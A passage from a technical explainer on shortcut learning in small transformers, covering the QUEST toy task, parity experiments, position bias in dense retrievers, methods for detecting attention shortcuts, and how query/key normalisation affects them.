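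In the one-layer QUEST toy model, the first token cannot accumulate influence this way. If the model's biased solutions rely partly on the answer's likely position, as Govindarajan and colleagues suggest, the model must have learned to do this from the data.

### Can a model abandon its shortcut?

Both of these studies used shortcuts that are rarely or never wrong in training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) instead varied how often the shortcut is wrong, and found that some models do better when it is right more often.

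The input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label says whether their sum is odd or even. The magnitude shortcut uses only the largest number, and the position shortcut uses only the first. For the sequence 7, 12, 3, 18, 5, the sum is 45, so the correct label is "odd". The magnitude shortcut gives "even" because the largest number is 18. The position shortcut gives "odd" because the first number is 7.

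The spurious ratio $r$ is the share of training samples in which the shortcut gives the correct label. At $r = 0.5$, the shortcut is no better than guessing. Chou and Hoang tested each model on samples in which the shortcut is always wrong, so a model that relies on it completely scores 0% and a model that guesses scores 50%. They checked accuracy on these samples every 100 epochs and counted a run as generalizing if it reached 100% at any check. Each cell shows the percentage of 30 runs that generalized, with the magnitude shortcut before the slash and the position shortcut after it.

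| Model | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 33 / 3 | 7 / 23 | 0 / 7 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 10 / 3 | 10 / 33 | 3 / 3 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 10 / 0 | 27 / 53 | 53 / 67 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 / 0 | 43 / 67 | 77 / 77 |

Two-layer models learned the general rule more often when the shortcut was more reliable, in up to 77% of runs for both shortcuts. One-layer models almost never generalized at $r = 0.9$.

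In the successful runs, the models first learned the shortcut and gave wrong answers on almost all samples where it fails. Then, after a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs, accuracy on these samples rose to 100%, while accuracy on the others stayed high.

The attention weights changed too. Concentrated attention is a fault in this task because the sum depends on all five numbers. With the magnitude shortcut at $r = 0.9$, the two-layer, two-head models that generalized ended with 22% of attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in those that didn't generalize. One-layer, one-head models kept 99% on it. With the position shortcut, attention on the first number in the two-layer, two-head models peaked at 67% and fell to 31% by the time the models generalized.

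Chou and Hoang explain the second phase by saturation. Once the samples that the shortcut solves produce little gradient, the samples where it fails dominate the gradient. In a model with enough capacity, their gradients could then build the general rule. In one-layer, one-head models trained with $r = 0.9$, the gradient at the end of training was 8.8 times as large for a set of samples where the shortcut fails as for a set of the same size where it works. In two-layer, two-head models, it was 16.8 times as large.

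But a ratio of about 9 is also what one would expect of a model that is stuck. Let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the samples where the shortcut is correct and $g_f$ that of the samples where it fails. The gradient of the whole training set is

$$r\,g_c + (1-r)\,g_f$$

If training has converged, this sum is zero, so $g_f$ must point in the opposite direction to $g_c$ and be $r/(1-r)$ times as long. The predicted ratio of their lengths is 9 at $r = 0.9$ and 2.33 at $r = 0.7$. In the one-layer, one-head models, the measured ratios were 8.8 and 2.37, and the two gradients were almost exactly opposed, with cosines of −0.98 and −0.95. The failing samples therefore produce large gradients, but the many nearly solved samples cancel them. Saturation alone doesn't explain why two-layer models escape the shortcut. Their higher ratio is hard to interpret because it varies widely between runs and was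 measured at the end of training, when many of the models had already generalized.

Another explanation fits the results at least as well. Learning the parity of a sum from scratch is hard because knowing the parity of any single number doesn't help predict the label. When a shortcut predicts the label, training rewards the model for encoding whether numbers are odd or even, which the general rule also requires. At $r = 0.5$ there is no such intermediate step. Chou and Hoang's measurements are consistent with this explanation. They correlated the output of a head's output-value circuit with the parity of each number, and the highest possible correlation was 0.867. When the magnitude shortcut was strongest in two-layer, two-head models, the correlation was already 0.80 at $r = 0.9$ but only 0.29 at $r = 0.5$.

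This would also explain results from a version with three classes, where the label is the remainder of the sum after division by 3 and a position shortcut is right a third of the time by chance. Two-layer, two-head models generalized in 0% of runs at this chance level, in 90% when the shortcut was right half of the time, and in 93% when it was right 15% of the time. A shortcut that is right less often than chance still carries information about the label, so the model can learn to encode remainders from it. The experiments don't separate this explanation from saturation, and Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational. A direct test would be to give a model the parity of each number as an input and see whether imbalance still helps.

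The 77% also includes runs that later lost the general rule. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head models reached 100% on the magnitude task at $r = 0.9$, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly the shortcut's performance. Deeper models didn't always generalize more often, either. With three classes and the magnitude shortcut, one-layer, one-head models generalized in up to 50% of runs, while no two-layer configuration exceeded 27%.

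### Why did the QUEST runs not recover?

The failed QUEST runs kept using the bias vector until training ended. Training length, model capacity or the task itself could explain the difference.

Chou and Hoang trained for 15,000 epochs, or 60,000 updates at their batch size, while Govindarajan and colleagues trained their QUEST runs for 50 epochs. Epochs are a poor basis for comparison because the batch sizes differ. With batches of 32, the QUEST runs would also reach 60,000 updates if the training set had 38,400 samples. Many of Chou and Hoang's models recovered late, so some QUEST runs might have recovered with more training.

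Model capacity is a reason to doubt this. At $r = 0.9$, Chou and Hoang's models, which have one layer and one head like the QUEST toy model, failed to generalize in all 30 runs with the magnitude shortcut and in 28 of 30 with the position shortcut. Chou and Hoang suggest that in a two-layer model, the second layer can learn the true rule while the first retains the shortcut. A one-layer model cannot divide the work this way. However, one layer is enough to learn the general rule in the QUEST task, because models with standard attention learned it in some runs.

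The tasks also differ in what happens when the shortcut fails. In the parity task, the shortcut then gives the opposite of the correct answer, so all of these samples consistently train the model against it. In the QUEST task, the bias vector is sometimes absent but never wrong, so the errors give no such consistent signal. At 50%, the bias vector is still useful because it is always right in the half of the samples that contain it, while the parity shortcut is right in only half of the samples, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

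The comparison suggests that both the small model and the absent cue make recovery harder in the QUEST task, but it doesn't show which matters more. Training the toy model for much longer, with one layer and with two, would separate the effect of training length from that of capacity. Adding a few samples in which a wrong token lies near $b$ would test the effect of contradicting the cue.

### Position bias in dense retrievers

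The clearest evidence outside toy tasks comes from search. A dense retriever turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Retrieval here means finding a document in a collection, but the model still has to pick up the relevant passage within each one. Many dense retrievers do worse when this passage comes late in the document.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested whether training data can cause position bias. They took Wikipedia articles and had a language model write queries that only the beginning, middle or end of an article could answer. They used three other models to check that the intended part was the best match. They then fine-tuned eight pretrained models on about 41,000 examples each, with the evidence always at the beginning, always in the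 middle, always at the end, or evenly distributed. The training sets had the same mix of document lengths, and each model's settings were otherwise identical.

All eight models came to favor the position they had been trained on. For example, the language model Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on evidence near the start of a passage after training on beginnings, but 0.415 after training on ends. For evidence late in the passage, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702. (The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for placing the right document near the top of its first ten results.)

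Yu and colleagues summarized how much position matters with the Position Sensitivity Index, which is one minus the ratio of a model's worst score to its best score across positions. A value of 0 means that position makes no difference. The table gives the index for five of the eight models on SQuAD-PosQ, a test set sorted by the position of the answer.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | End | Evenly distributed |
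|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Every model had its lowest value when trained on evenly distributed evidence, 57% to 87% below the value from its worst one-sided training set. The models gained this robustness with little or no loss in average performance on the same test. The evenly trained version had the highest average score for five of the eight models and was at most 0.007 behind the best version for the other three.

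In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues moved the same passage to ten different positions in a document and left the rest unchanged. After training on beginnings, Qwen3-0.6B and ModernBERT-base, a smaller version of the model in the table, gave the highest similarity when the passage was in the first position. After training on ends, they gave the highest similarity when it was in the ninth. This is good evidence that the models respond to position itself, and not only to the kinds of content that appear at the start or end of an article. However, the queries are synthetic, and Yu and colleagues concede that the experiment doesn't fully separate position from the role a passage plays in the text. They also don't claim that data are the only cause, since some tendencies from pretraining survived.

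TinyLlama-NoPE has a causal mask but no position encoding. Under these conditions, the two-layer models of Wu and colleagues could learn only a preference for the beginning, but TinyLlama-NoPE also learned to prefer the middle or the end. Yu and colleagues point out that the mask, the padding and the use of the last token as the document's vector still provide clues about position. A large pretrained model may be able to use these clues where a two-layer model could not.

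Balanced data helped here but usually gave the worst results for two-layer models in Chou and Hoang's parity tasks. Both findings can be true if balance helps only when a model can learn the general rule without the shortcut. A pretrained language model already represents much of a text's meaning, so it can learn to match content directly. A small transformer trained from random weights has no comparable advantage on parity.

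Standard benchmarks can hide the benefit of balanced data. On FEVER and HotpotQA, where the evidence is mostly near the beginning of the document, models trained on beginnings scored 0.491 and 0.338 on average, compared with 0.357 and 0.284 for models trained on balanced data. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the models trained on balanced data scored higher, at 0.393 compared with 0.351.

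## How can a shortcut be detected in a small attention model?

Suppose one trained copy of the QUEST toy model follows the general rule, while another has what Govindarajan and colleagues call the biased solution and finds the answer reliably only when the answer lies near the bias vector $b$. On a biased sample, both copies attend to the answer token and output its class. Telling them apart requires testing them on other samples, inspecting their weights, or deliberately changing the input or the model.

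The numbers below come from idealized versions of the two models, with 20 tokens per sequence. In the shortcut model from the earlier example, the effective attention direction $w$ points along $b$, and biased answers have a logit of 13. In the general model, the answer has a logit of 6 in every sample and the other tokens have a logit of 0.

### Accuracy with and without the cue

The easiest step is to compute accuracy separately for biased and unbiased samples, because overall accuracy doesn't show the gap between them. On an even mix, a model that solves every biased sample and 40% of the unbiased ones scores 70%, the same as a model that solves 70% of each kind.

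Govindarajan and colleagues classify their runs by training and test accuracy. A biased solution reaches 50% to 80% in training and 20% to 40% on the test set, while a correct one exceeds 90% on both. The test set must consist mostly of unbiased samples, because a model that finds $b$ would score at least 50% on an even mix. Some runs may also have involved memorization. If half the training samples are biased and a model solves all of them, 80% training accuracy means it also solves 60% of the unbiased training samples, well above its score on new ones.

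A test accuracy of 20% to 40% doesn't show that the model finds any unbiased answers, even though chance is 10%. Position 10 holds the answer in about 20% of samples, so a model that always copies the class from that position is right 28% of the time. With 20 tokens, guessing the most frequent class in the sequence is right about 21% of the time. Placing the answers uniformly at random tests whether the model relies on position. Copying from position 10 is then right only 14.5% of the time, while a model that picks up unbiased answers lying roughly along $b$ keeps its accuracy.

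### Putting the cue on the wrong token

Accuracy shows that a model fails. A test sample can also show which rule the model followed, but only if the cue and the answer are in different places.

Kawata and colleagues built such samples for their copying task, where the answer follows the first of two trigger tokens. Suppose a model has trained on sequences with 3 to 8 filler tokens before the first trigger and the same number between the answer and the second trigger. The test sequence has 2 filler tokens in the first gap and 10 in the second. The answer is therefore at position 4, while the midpoint of the sequence is position 8 and the answer in the shortest training sequences was at position 5. A model that outputs the token from position 8 is using the midpoint shortcut, and one that outputs the token from position 5 is using the strongest position link from training.

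Kawata and colleagues counted both errors in one-layer and three-layer models, and both became rarer as the range of training lengths widened. An error that a theory predicts in advance is much better evidence than a low score. (Sometimes the wrong token happens to equal the right one, and they left those cases in. In the QUEST task, with ten classes, this would affect one sample in ten, so a decoy should always have a different class from the answer.)

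Copying $b$ into a wrong token to make a decoy would be an unfair test for the QUEST task. Because $b$ is typically as long as an unbiased answer, a model using the general rule would find two plausible answers in the sequence, and choosing the decoy would not be a mistake.

A better decoy points along $b$ but has the length of an ordinary token. Such a token could occur by chance, though rarely, so the correct answer stays clear. If the keys are computed from the normalized input, layer normalization stretches the decoy to a length of about 4.3, close to the 4.4 of a normalized biased answer. The general model should ignore the decoy, but the shortcut model then gives it a logit of about 12.5 and 99% of the attention, unless the true answer also happens to lie along $b$.

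One can also draw a new vector $b'$ from the same distribution and use it to generate biased samples. The general model should solve these samples, while the shortcut model should solve them only to the extent that $b'$ resembles $b$.

### Attention weight and entropy

The next step is to measure the entropy of the attention weights, again by subgroup. In the shortcut model, the entropy is about 0.03 nats on biased samples and typically about 0.7 on unbiased ones, which averages to roughly 0.4. In the general model, it is 0.3 on both. Average entropy therefore can't separate the two models.

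Entropy on unbiased samples looks more promising, but it depends on the length of $w$. If $w$ were twice as long, the shortcut model's entropy on these samples would fall to about 0.1, below the general model's. Its attention would be very sharp but on the wrong token in most samples.

The attention weight on the answer token is a far better measure. In the general model, it is high in every sample. In the shortcut model, it is close to 1 on biased samples and close to 0 on most unbiased ones. Some unbiased answers lie along $b$ and get a lot of attention, so the whole distribution is worth plotting.

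### Does attention explain a prediction?

These readings matter only if the model's output depends on where it attends. In the toy model it must, because the [CLS] token receives information from the sequence through a single attention step, and no other token reveals the answer's class. If the answer gets almost no attention weight, the model can't be retrieving it, but a large weight doesn't guarantee retrieval because the value matrix could discard the answer's information.

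Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain the predictions of larger models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) took trained text models and, for each input, searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the output almost unchanged. They found such weights for many inputs. They argued that if very different weights give the same prediction, there is no special reason to treat the original weights as its explanation.

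Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced those alternative weights. Weights adjusted separately for each input are far less constrained than weights that a single set of parameters must produce across a dataset. The work they were responding to also had no baseline for how much attention varies between ordinary models. They claimed only that attention provides *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

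Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained entire models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), these adversarial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the test favors attention, because a model that must also reproduce the original's mistakes will tend to learn similar patterns from the data.

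A later result is closer to retrieval. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training adversarial models produced different attention for text classification, but not for question answering or natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). This makes sense at least for question answering, because many words in a film review can support the same verdict, while a model that has to copy one item needs to read that item.

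The dispute has since moved towards experiments that change the model. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review this development and distinguish plausible explanations, which match human intuition, from faithful ones, which correctly predict the effect of removing a component. Attention can give a plausible explanation without giving a faithful one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still holds that a model's output does not uniquely determine its attention.

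*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) similarly reports that average attention was useless for predicting when a language model would use a word it had been told not to use. In the hard cases, average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Averages over all heads could still hide a difference in a few of them.

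Vashisht and Ramaswamy found that faster query-key learning sharpened attention on annotated words. Comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability when the important words are removed, rose from 0.38 to 0.53 on SQuAD and from 0.40 to 0.48 on HateXplain. But they warn that sharper attention doesn't necessarily give a faithful explanation, and that nobody should rely on it alone in high-stakes settings.

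On a biased sample, both toy models depend on the answer token, so even a perfectly faithful attention map would not show whether a model uses a shortcut.

### Why key norms can mislead

In the failed QUEST runs, biased answers had much longer keys than unbiased answers and ordinary tokens, whose keys were about the same length. This pattern is not a reliable test for the shortcut in standard attention, because the same model can have very different key norms.

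Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace the query $q$ by $A^{-\top}q$ and replace every key $k$ by $Ak$. Then

$$(A^{-\top}q)^\top (Ak) = q^\top A^{-1}A\,k = q^\top k$$

so every logit stays the same, and with it every attention weight and every output. One makes this change in the weights by replacing $W_Q$ with $A^{-\top}W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $AW_K$. Here is an example with two-dimensional vectors and an $A$ that divides the first entry by 4 and multiplies the second by 4:

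| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (1, 0.5) | (4, 0.125) |
| Key of the biased answer | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Key of an ordinary token | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Length of the biased answer's key | 4 | 1 |
| Length of the ordinary token's key | 1 | 4 |
| Dot product with the biased answer's key | 4 | 4 |
| Dot product with the ordinary token's key | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The biased answer has a longer key than the ordinary token before the change and a shorter one afterwards, but it gets most of the attention in both cases. Comparing key norms within a model therefore doesn't help detect the shortcut either.

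The angles also change, with the cosine between the query and the ordinary token's key falling from 0.45 to 0.03. So we can't tell from the finished model's behavior whether a token scores high because its key is long or because its key points the right way. This is a problem for the argument of Govindarajan and colleagues that long keys "steal attention", at least as a description of a trained model with standard attention.

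Key norms are still worth recording because they can be comparable between runs with the same initialization and optimizer. Gradient flow ties the sizes of the query and key matrices together, so the $A$ that results from training isn't arbitrary. But when key norms are used as evidence about a finished model, they need support from a measurement that doesn't depend on $A$.

### Comparing $w$ with the cue

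The vector $w$ meets that requirement, because the two changes cancel:

$$(AW_K)^\top A^{-\top} q = W_K^\top q = w$$

It is also easy to compute in the toy model. The simplest check is to compute its cosine with $b$, after filling in zeros for the class entries of $b$. In 20 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.22 in absolute value, so 0.3 is weak evidence of alignment and 0.9 is strong evidence. If the keys are computed from normalized tokens, $b$ should be normalized the same way first.

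A cosine doesn't show how much the cue contributes to the attention, though. For that, let $\hat b$ be $b$ scaled to length 1 and split each token's score into two parts:

$$w\cdot x = (w\cdot\hat b)(\hat b\cdot x) + w_\perp\cdot x$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the component of $w$ perpendicular to $b$. Averaging each part over the answer tokens and subtracting its average over ordinary tokens gives that part's contribution to the answer's lead. In the shortcut model, the part along $b$ should account for nearly all of the lead in biased samples, and neither part should give the answer a consistent lead in unbiased samples. In the general model, the perpendicular part should give the answer a lead in both kinds of sample.

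The general model might still have a noticeable component along $b$. A model that learns the cue before the general rule is under only weak pressure to unlearn the cue, because it never marks a wrong token. Alignment with $b$ shows that a model can use the cue, but testing whether it needs the cue requires interventions.

### Interventions

One way to detect a shortcut is to remove the cue from a biased sample by replacing the real-valued part of the answer token with one from the unbiased distribution, leaving everything else unchanged. The shortcut model's accuracy should fall to its level on unbiased samples, while the general model's should stay above 90%. In the toy task, this gives the same result as comparing biased and unbiased samples, because they differ only in the cue. In real data, the two groups usually differ in other ways too, and editing the same sample rules out those differences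 as the cause of a drop in accuracy.

**Replacing the attention pattern** can show which part of the model relies on the shortcut. The test overrides the shortcut model's attention weights on unbiased samples, giving the answer a weight of 0.996, as it would have in a biased sample. If accuracy jumps, the output-value circuit and the later layers can read any answer, and the fault is in the query-key circuit. If accuracy stays low, the later layers depend on $b$ as well. They may, for example, have learned to spread their prediction over all classes whenever $b$ is absent. The reverse swap, giving the general model the shortcut model's weights on unbiased samples, should make the general model fail.

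**Deleting the cue from $w$.** Replacing $W_K$ with $W_K(I-\hat b\hat b^\top)$ removes the component of $w$ along $b$ and leaves the rest. The idealized shortcut model then attends equally to all tokens. Its accuracy on biased samples should fall to about 21%, since the best it can do with an even mixture is guess the most frequent class. The general model should hardly change.

Deleting a direction from $w$ also shortens it, which softens attention no matter which direction is deleted. To control for this, one can rescale the remaining vector to the original length and measure accuracy again. If accuracy on biased samples is still low, the missing direction is responsible rather than the softer attention.

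Kadem and Zheng discuss one general problem with interventions of this kind, which is that they can put the network in a state it never encounters in normal use, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the component. Researchers who remove a whole attention head often replace its output with its average over the dataset, because an output of zero may be unusual. The 0.996 above serves a similar purpose.

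The other problem is that heads can be redundant. If two heads find $b$, deleting it from only one may have no effect, which makes the cue look unimportant. This can't happen in the toy model, which has only one head, but in a larger model one would need to delete the direction from several heads at once.

The size of the intervention also matters. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added up to 2 to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer of four language models. At the largest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, while the larger LLaMA model showed preliminary signs of harm. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly canceled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average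 attention mostly describes a model's behavior and does not limit its retrieval.

This experiment gives only limited support for that conclusion. In OPT-1.3B, the average weight rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, a small change in absolute terms. They verified the shift at a distance of 5 tokens but not at the 40 to 90 tokens where they report no effect, a gap they acknowledge. They also ran each LLaMA model with only two seeds. Spreading a bias over all heads is also a poor test of the effect on a single head that performs the retrieval. In the toy model, replacing the pattern raises the answer's weight from almost 0 to nearly 1.

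### Expected readings

The table applies the steps to both models. Entries marked P are predictions, mostly from the idealized models. The others are results that Govindarajan and colleagues report.

| Measurement | Shortcut model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 50–80% | Over 90% |
| Test accuracy | 20–40% | Over 90% |
| Accuracy on biased samples | Near 100% (P) | Over 90% (P) |
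| Short decoy along $b$ in an unbiased sample | Usually outputs the decoy's class (P) | Outputs the answer's class (P) |
| Answer's weight, biased samples | 0.996 (P) | 0.955 (P) |
| Answer's weight, unbiased samples | Near 0 in most (P) | 0.955 (P) |
| Entropy, biased samples | 0.03 (P) | 0.3 (P) |
| Entropy, unbiased samples | 0.7, or 0.1 if $w$ is twice as long (P) | 0.3 (P) |
| Keys of biased answers | Much longer than other keys | No firm prediction |
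| Keys of unbiased answers | About as long as ordinary keys | No firm prediction |
| Cosine of $w$ and $b$ | Near 1 (P) | Lower, but perhaps not zero (P) |
| Accuracy on biased samples without the cue | 20–40% (P) | Over 90% (P) |
| Accuracy on unbiased samples with attention forced onto the answer | High, unless later layers need $b$ (P) | Unchanged (P) |
| Accuracy on biased samples after deleting $b$ from $w$ | About 21% (P) | Nearly unchanged (P) |

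A real run could produce results between those in the columns. For example, a model might use the general rule but rely on $b$ when both are available. It would pass the accuracy tests on unbiased samples, and deleting $b$ from $w$ would somewhat reduce its accuracy on biased ones.

### Discarding tokens in image models

In a deep Vision Transformer there is no single $w$ to inspect, but one can still remove tokens from the input. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, do this one token at a time. An image of standard size gives 196 tokens. If $\hat y$ is the model's confidence in the correct class and $\hat y_{-k}$ its confidence without token $k$, the token's influence is

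$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}$$

Earlier methods often covered part of the image with a gray or black patch, which can mislead a network because the patch is itself a visible feature. A transformer accepts sequences of different lengths, so the token for that part can be removed instead.

Kang and colleagues then check whether the influential tokens lie inside the box that human annotators drew around the object. Their Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) is the largest influence outside the box divided by the largest influence inside it. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) uses averages instead of maxima. A value above 1 means the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

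They tested three models with the same architecture on the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole image. One model had supervised training. The other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned from unlabeled images. The table shows average scores for the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

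| Score | Images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI | All models correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI | At least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI | All models correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI | At least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings in every row, so the training method matters even when the architecture doesn't change. Kang and colleagues conclude that both scores are generally higher for misclassified images. For M-TSI this holds in all three models, but for A-TSI it holds only in DINO. The scores also vary a lot between images, and the standard deviation of M-TSI exceeds its average in every group.

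Among correctly classified images, those of ping-pong balls, hockey pucks and space bars had the highest M-TSI. These objects are tiny, sometimes no larger than one token, and the model infers them from the scene. It is debatable whether that counts as a shortcut. The clearest shortcuts were in images whose most influential tokens covered a watermark. In a separate test on mammograms, high scores helped identify images where the model relied on regions outside the breast, though Kang and colleagues show only a few examples.

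Kang and colleagues compared token influence with GradCAM, a common technique for drawing heat maps of important regions. Masking the 20 most important tokens lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.20 when token influence chose the tokens and by 0.11 when GradCAM did. This comparison favors token influence because it by definition picks tokens whose removal lowers confidence. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the method against images with known shortcuts. Redundancy is a problem here too, because if a watermark covers two tokens and either is enough for the model's prediction, removing one changes nothing.

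In the QUEST task, discarding tokens distinguishes a shortcut model from a general one only on unbiased samples. In a biased sample, the cue and the answer are in the same token, so removing it hurts both models equally. In most unbiased samples, removing the answer ruins the general model's prediction but hardly affects the shortcut model's. The method is therefore best at finding cues that are separate from the answer, such as a watermark beside a bird.

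### When nobody knows the cue

Most of these steps require having a particular shortcut in mind. Without one, it is still easy to start with the one-layer model, because $w$ is a direction in the space of input tokens. One can sort all tokens in the dataset by $w\cdot x$ and inspect those with the highest values. In the shortcut model, most of these would be biased answers clustered around $b$.

The model's mistakes can also help reveal a shortcut. Suppose the model solves all biased training samples and 30% of the others. Biased samples then make up 77% of the solved samples and none of the unsolved ones. Subtracting the average answer token in the unsolved samples from the average in the solved samples therefore gives at least roughly $0.77\,b$, and more if the solved unbiased answers also lean towards $b$. This recovers the cue's direction without labels for the cue. Simple averages will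 miss a cue with no fixed direction, such as an unusual length.

Published studies of small transformers mostly start from a known cue. Kawata and colleagues knew which position links to look for in the query-key matrix, and Chou and Hoang knew that parity mattered before they searched for it in a head's output. In image models, token influence can help identify possible cues. Kang and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by M-TSI and looked through several hundred high-scoring images. They found actual cues, such as people in pictures of sports equipment, but also misplaced boxes and nearly identical classes.

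The decoy and deletion tests apply to any candidate as before. If training takes little compute, generating a new dataset with a different $b$ and training again is an even more direct test. If the new $w$ lines up with the new $b$, the cue in the data determined where the model looks. Failing to find a candidate is much weaker evidence that the model has no shortcut, since it can pass every test if all the samples contain a cue that nobody thought to remove.

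## Does normalising queries or keys prevent the shortcut?

Normalising queries or keys can make the shortcut less likely, but it does not rule it out. In a toy task by Govindarajan and colleagues, models that normalised only the keys (QUEST) learned the general rule in 58% of runs, more often than models that used standard attention or normalised only the queries (QNorm). Models that normalised both (QKNorm) almost never learned it. The paper's explanation of why QKNorm failed does not hold up well.

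### What each formula leaves free

Normalizing a vector means dividing it by its own length, which gives $\bar q = q/\|q\|$ and $\bar k_j = k_j/\|k_j\|$.

| Variant | Logit | Growth it stops | Freedom it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d$ | None | None |
| QNorm | $\bar q\cdot k_j$ | Long queries no longer enlarge key updates | A query can't set its own sharpness through its length |
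| QKNorm, one scale per head | $c\,\bar q\cdot\bar k_j$ | Both directions | The freedoms that QNorm and QUEST remove |
| QKNorm, one scale per dimension | $(c_q\odot\bar q)\cdot(c_k\odot\bar k_j)$ | Both directions | Nearly the same |
| QUEST | $q\cdot\bar k_j$ | Long keys no longer enlarge query updates | A token can't gain weight through the length of its key |

QKNorm needs a learned scale because the dot product of two unit vectors never exceeds 1, which is too small for sharp attention. QUEST uses no scale, not even the usual $1/\sqrt d$, because the query can have any length.

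The gradients show which half of the mutual growth QUEST stops. With $r_j$ as the gradient on token $j$'s logit,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \sum_j r_j\,\bar k_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j} = \frac{r_j}{\|k_j\|}\left(q - (q\cdot\bar k_j)\,\bar k_j\right)$$

The first formula no longer contains the key lengths. In the second, a long query still produces large key updates, but these are perpendicular to the key, so they turn it without directly lengthening it. In the earlier model with two numbers, a constant pressure $g$ made the logit grow as $e^{2gt}$. In QUEST, if the angle stays fixed, the logit grows only in proportion to $gt$, and a twofold advantage of one cue over another stays about twofold. The query can still grow without limit, so QUEST does not bound the logits.

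### The case for normalizing only the keys

Govindarajan and colleagues argue that each token should set the sharpness of its own attention through the length of its query, but should not "steal attention globally" through a long key. In QUEST, only the angle between query and key determines which token ranks first.

Here is how this affects the bias vector $b$ in the toy task. Suppose the query has length 1 and points the same way as the key of $b$. After layer normalization, a token has a length of about 4.5. A biased answer has a component of about 4.4 along $b$, and an ordinary token might have one of 1. Now let $W_K$ stretch the direction of $b$ and leave all others alone (the standard scores omit the factor $1/\sqrt d$):

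| Stretch of $b$ | Standard: biased answer / ordinary token | Lead | QUEST: biased answer / ordinary token | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 / 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.98 / 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 13.2 / 3.0 | 10.2 | 1.00 / 0.57 | 0.43 |

Stretching $b$ triples the biased answer's lead in standard attention. In QUEST it shrinks the lead, because the biased answer was already well aligned and stretching makes the ordinary token more similar to it. Amplifying $b$ in the key matrix, as happened in the failed runs with standard attention and QNorm, therefore has little benefit when training with QUEST.

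But the first row shows that QUEST can use the shortcut without any stretching. A lead of 0.76 per unit of query length becomes a lead of 6 when the query reaches a length of about 8. The biased answer then gets roughly 95% of the attention among 20 tokens. The formula doesn't stop $q$ from aligning with $b$, and 42% of the QUEST runs failed to learn the general rule. Govindarajan and colleagues ran each variant over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, and that figure covers the whole grid, including poor settings, so a well-tuned run may do better.

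### Why did normalizing both fail?

Govindarajan and colleagues observed many degenerate solutions with QKNorm, meaning that both training and test accuracy stayed at chance. They attribute this to normalization, which discards the lengths of the query and key vectors. Those lengths would otherwise identify an unbiased answer, because its vector is unusually long.

QUEST also discards the lengths of the keys and keeps only the length of the query. In this task, the query's length carries no information about the input because the [CLS] query is the same in every sample. The following argument is not in the QUEST paper.

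Take any trained QUEST model and write its logits as

$$q\cdot\bar k_j = \|q\|\;\bar q\cdot\bar k_j$$

Since $q$ is constant, $\|q\|$ is just a number. A QKNorm head with $c = \|q\|$ and the same weights has identical logits for every input. The version with one scale per dimension can do the same, because $c_q\odot c_k\odot\bar q$ can equal any fixed vector, including $q$. Queries of the other tokens don't matter here, as the model reads only the [CLS] output after a single layer. So QUEST and both versions of QKNorm can express exactly the same attention patterns in this task, and if QUEST can represent the general rule, so can they. (With several different queries, the equivalence breaks down.)

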